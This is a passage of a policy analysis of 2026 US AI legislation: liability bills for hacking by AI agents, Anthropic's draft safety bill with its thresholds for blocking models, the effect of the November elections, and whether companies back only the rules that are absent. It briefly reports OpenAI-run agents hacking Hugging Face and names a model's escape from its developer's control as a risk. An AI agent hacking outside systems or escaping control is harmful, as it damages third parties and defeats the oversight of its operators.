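At a Senate hearing the next day, Hawley argued that developers should pay for damage their agents cause. He also opposed letting companies write their own rules or giving them an antitrust exemption, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Weil favours such an exemption. Four subscribers to AI services had already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over their recent pledges to slow down, alleging unlawful coordination.

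On 1 October Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It builds on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, which already lets victims sue if they have lost at least $5,000. Dickinson Wright points out that the existing law generally requires someone to have broken in knowingly or intentionally. This is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) suggests that one provision, which covers reckless damage, might reach a developer that switches off safeguards but leaves a connection to outside networks.

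The new bill sets separate standards for operators and developers, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. A company would be liable as an operator if it knowingly ran an agent and the agent recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Developers could face criminal as well as civil liability. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop the hacking.

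OpenAI both developed and operated the agents in the Hugging Face attack, and it knew they might be able to hack, because it was measuring that ability. A similar case under the bill would therefore focus on whether the safeguards were reasonable, much as a negligence case would. But negligence law often bars claims for purely financial harm. A victim like Hugging Face would avoid that bar if claims under the bill use the definition of loss in existing hacking law, which includes the cost of investigating and repairing a break-in. The threat of prison could also influence executives whose company could not pay the damages in full.

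Trahan released a draft of her CLAIM Act on 7 October. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, describes the claims as suits for damages by people harmed by AI systems, while Crowell & Moring present the bill mainly as a response to hacking. The bill would help victims much more if the final text imposes strict liability. If they have to prove negligence, it would chiefly guarantee them access to federal court.

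### Anthropic's draft

By 16 October Anthropic was circulating its own bill in Congress. The draft would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Outside evaluators would review each developer regularly and have 72 hours to notify the Commerce Department of an imminent danger, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

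The department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

Anthropic's draft federal law would override state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including SB 53, which the company had endorsed. In June, Anthropic had said states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The two positions are consistent only if the draft is strong enough to meet that condition. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker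 than the FRONTIER Act. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said it could make dangerous models harder to block than they are now. Anthropic replied that it would revise the language on state laws and reconsider the risk thresholds, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### What the November elections change

Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, and will control both chambers from January. They will be able to subpoena companies and choose which bills get hearings. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Politico reported that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws. Her version would also expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte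 had not agreed to the changes, but Trahan may proceed without him. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won a House seat and wants independently verified federal standards, with fines for breaking them.

Trump can still veto any of these bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to join them. They would usually need four Republican votes in the Senate just to end debate on an ordinary bill and send it to him.

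States can act without the president's signature. Democrats gained six governorships and the attorney general's office in five states, including Texas and Georgia. Attorneys general enforce most of the state laws and can bring their own suits. Florida's Republican attorney general is already asking a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party.

### Whether firms favour whichever instrument is absent

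The table shows what the main participants asked for.

| When | Who | Rules before harm | New claims for damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman | Federal licences | None |
| September 2023 | Blumenthal and Hawley | Licences and audits | Private suits |
| July 2024 | Anthropic | Safety plans, with no penalties before harm | None, but state penalties after a catastrophe |
| August 2024 | OpenAI | Federal rules instead of SB 1047 | None |
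| September 2025 | Durbin, Hawley and trial lawyers | Registration of foreign developers | Federal product liability |
| March 2026 | Blackburn | Bias audits | Broad developer liability |
| June 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan | Audits, incident reports and, in the FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | None |
| September 2026 | White House and six companies | Voluntary controls and audits | None |
| October 2026 | Hawley and Murphy | Court orders against hacking | Suits over hacking |
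| October 2026 | Trahan | None in the CLAIM Act | Easier suits against developers |
| October 2026 | Anthropic | Tests, evaluators and limited power to block models | None |

OpenAI's conduct gives the suspicion some support. It asked for licensing when no agency could grant a licence, then opposed a state bill that was much less demanding than licensing. Anthropic asked for deterrence after harm when California was about to give officials power to act before harm occurred. Two years later, it proposed a regulatory bill about two weeks after Hawley and Murphy announced their liability bill. The timing of the two bills is weak evidence, however, because Anthropic had already published the ideas behind its draft in June.

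Anthropic's record in California is evidence against the suspicion. It cautiously supported the amended SB 1047 and endorsed SB 53, each at a time when the bill could have become law within weeks. OpenAI's preference for federal rules also didn't change between 2023 and 2024.

A company that objects to a bill will usually say what it would prefer, which is normally something legislators are not about to pass. Even sincere companies could therefore show this pattern. A better test of sincerity is whether a company supports its preferred policy once legislators take it up. Anthropic largely did so when California amended SB 1047. Congress has never voted on a licensing bill like the one Altman described, so OpenAI has not faced that test.

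An explanation that fits better is that the companies often accept duties to plan, test and report, but resist giving outsiders power to stop a model or sue over it. Anthropic tried to limit officials' power to act before harm occurs in both 2024 and 2026, and the White House accord gives outsiders neither power. Altman's request for licences is the clearest exception.

Anthropic has an obvious motive for proposing to bar other agencies from suspending models, because the government forced it to suspend its own most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. But a judge would also make officials produce evidence, which is a good reason to involve one regardless of who benefits.

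The stronger objection to Anthropic's draft is that a dangerous model could keep running while a judge decides whether to suspend it. If a model earns $10 million a day and the judge needs a week, wrongly suspending it for that week costs the developer $70 million. Leaving it running has a higher expected cost if the chance of a $1 billion accident that week is above 7 percent, or if the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe is above 0.007 percent. For the largest risks, it would be safer to let officials suspend the model first and have a judge review the decision within days.

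Trial lawyers also have a motive, since they would earn fees from suits under the AI LEAD Act. Their argument for a federal claim is still persuasive where existing law gives victims no remedy, as may be the case when an AI agent's attack causes purely financial losses.
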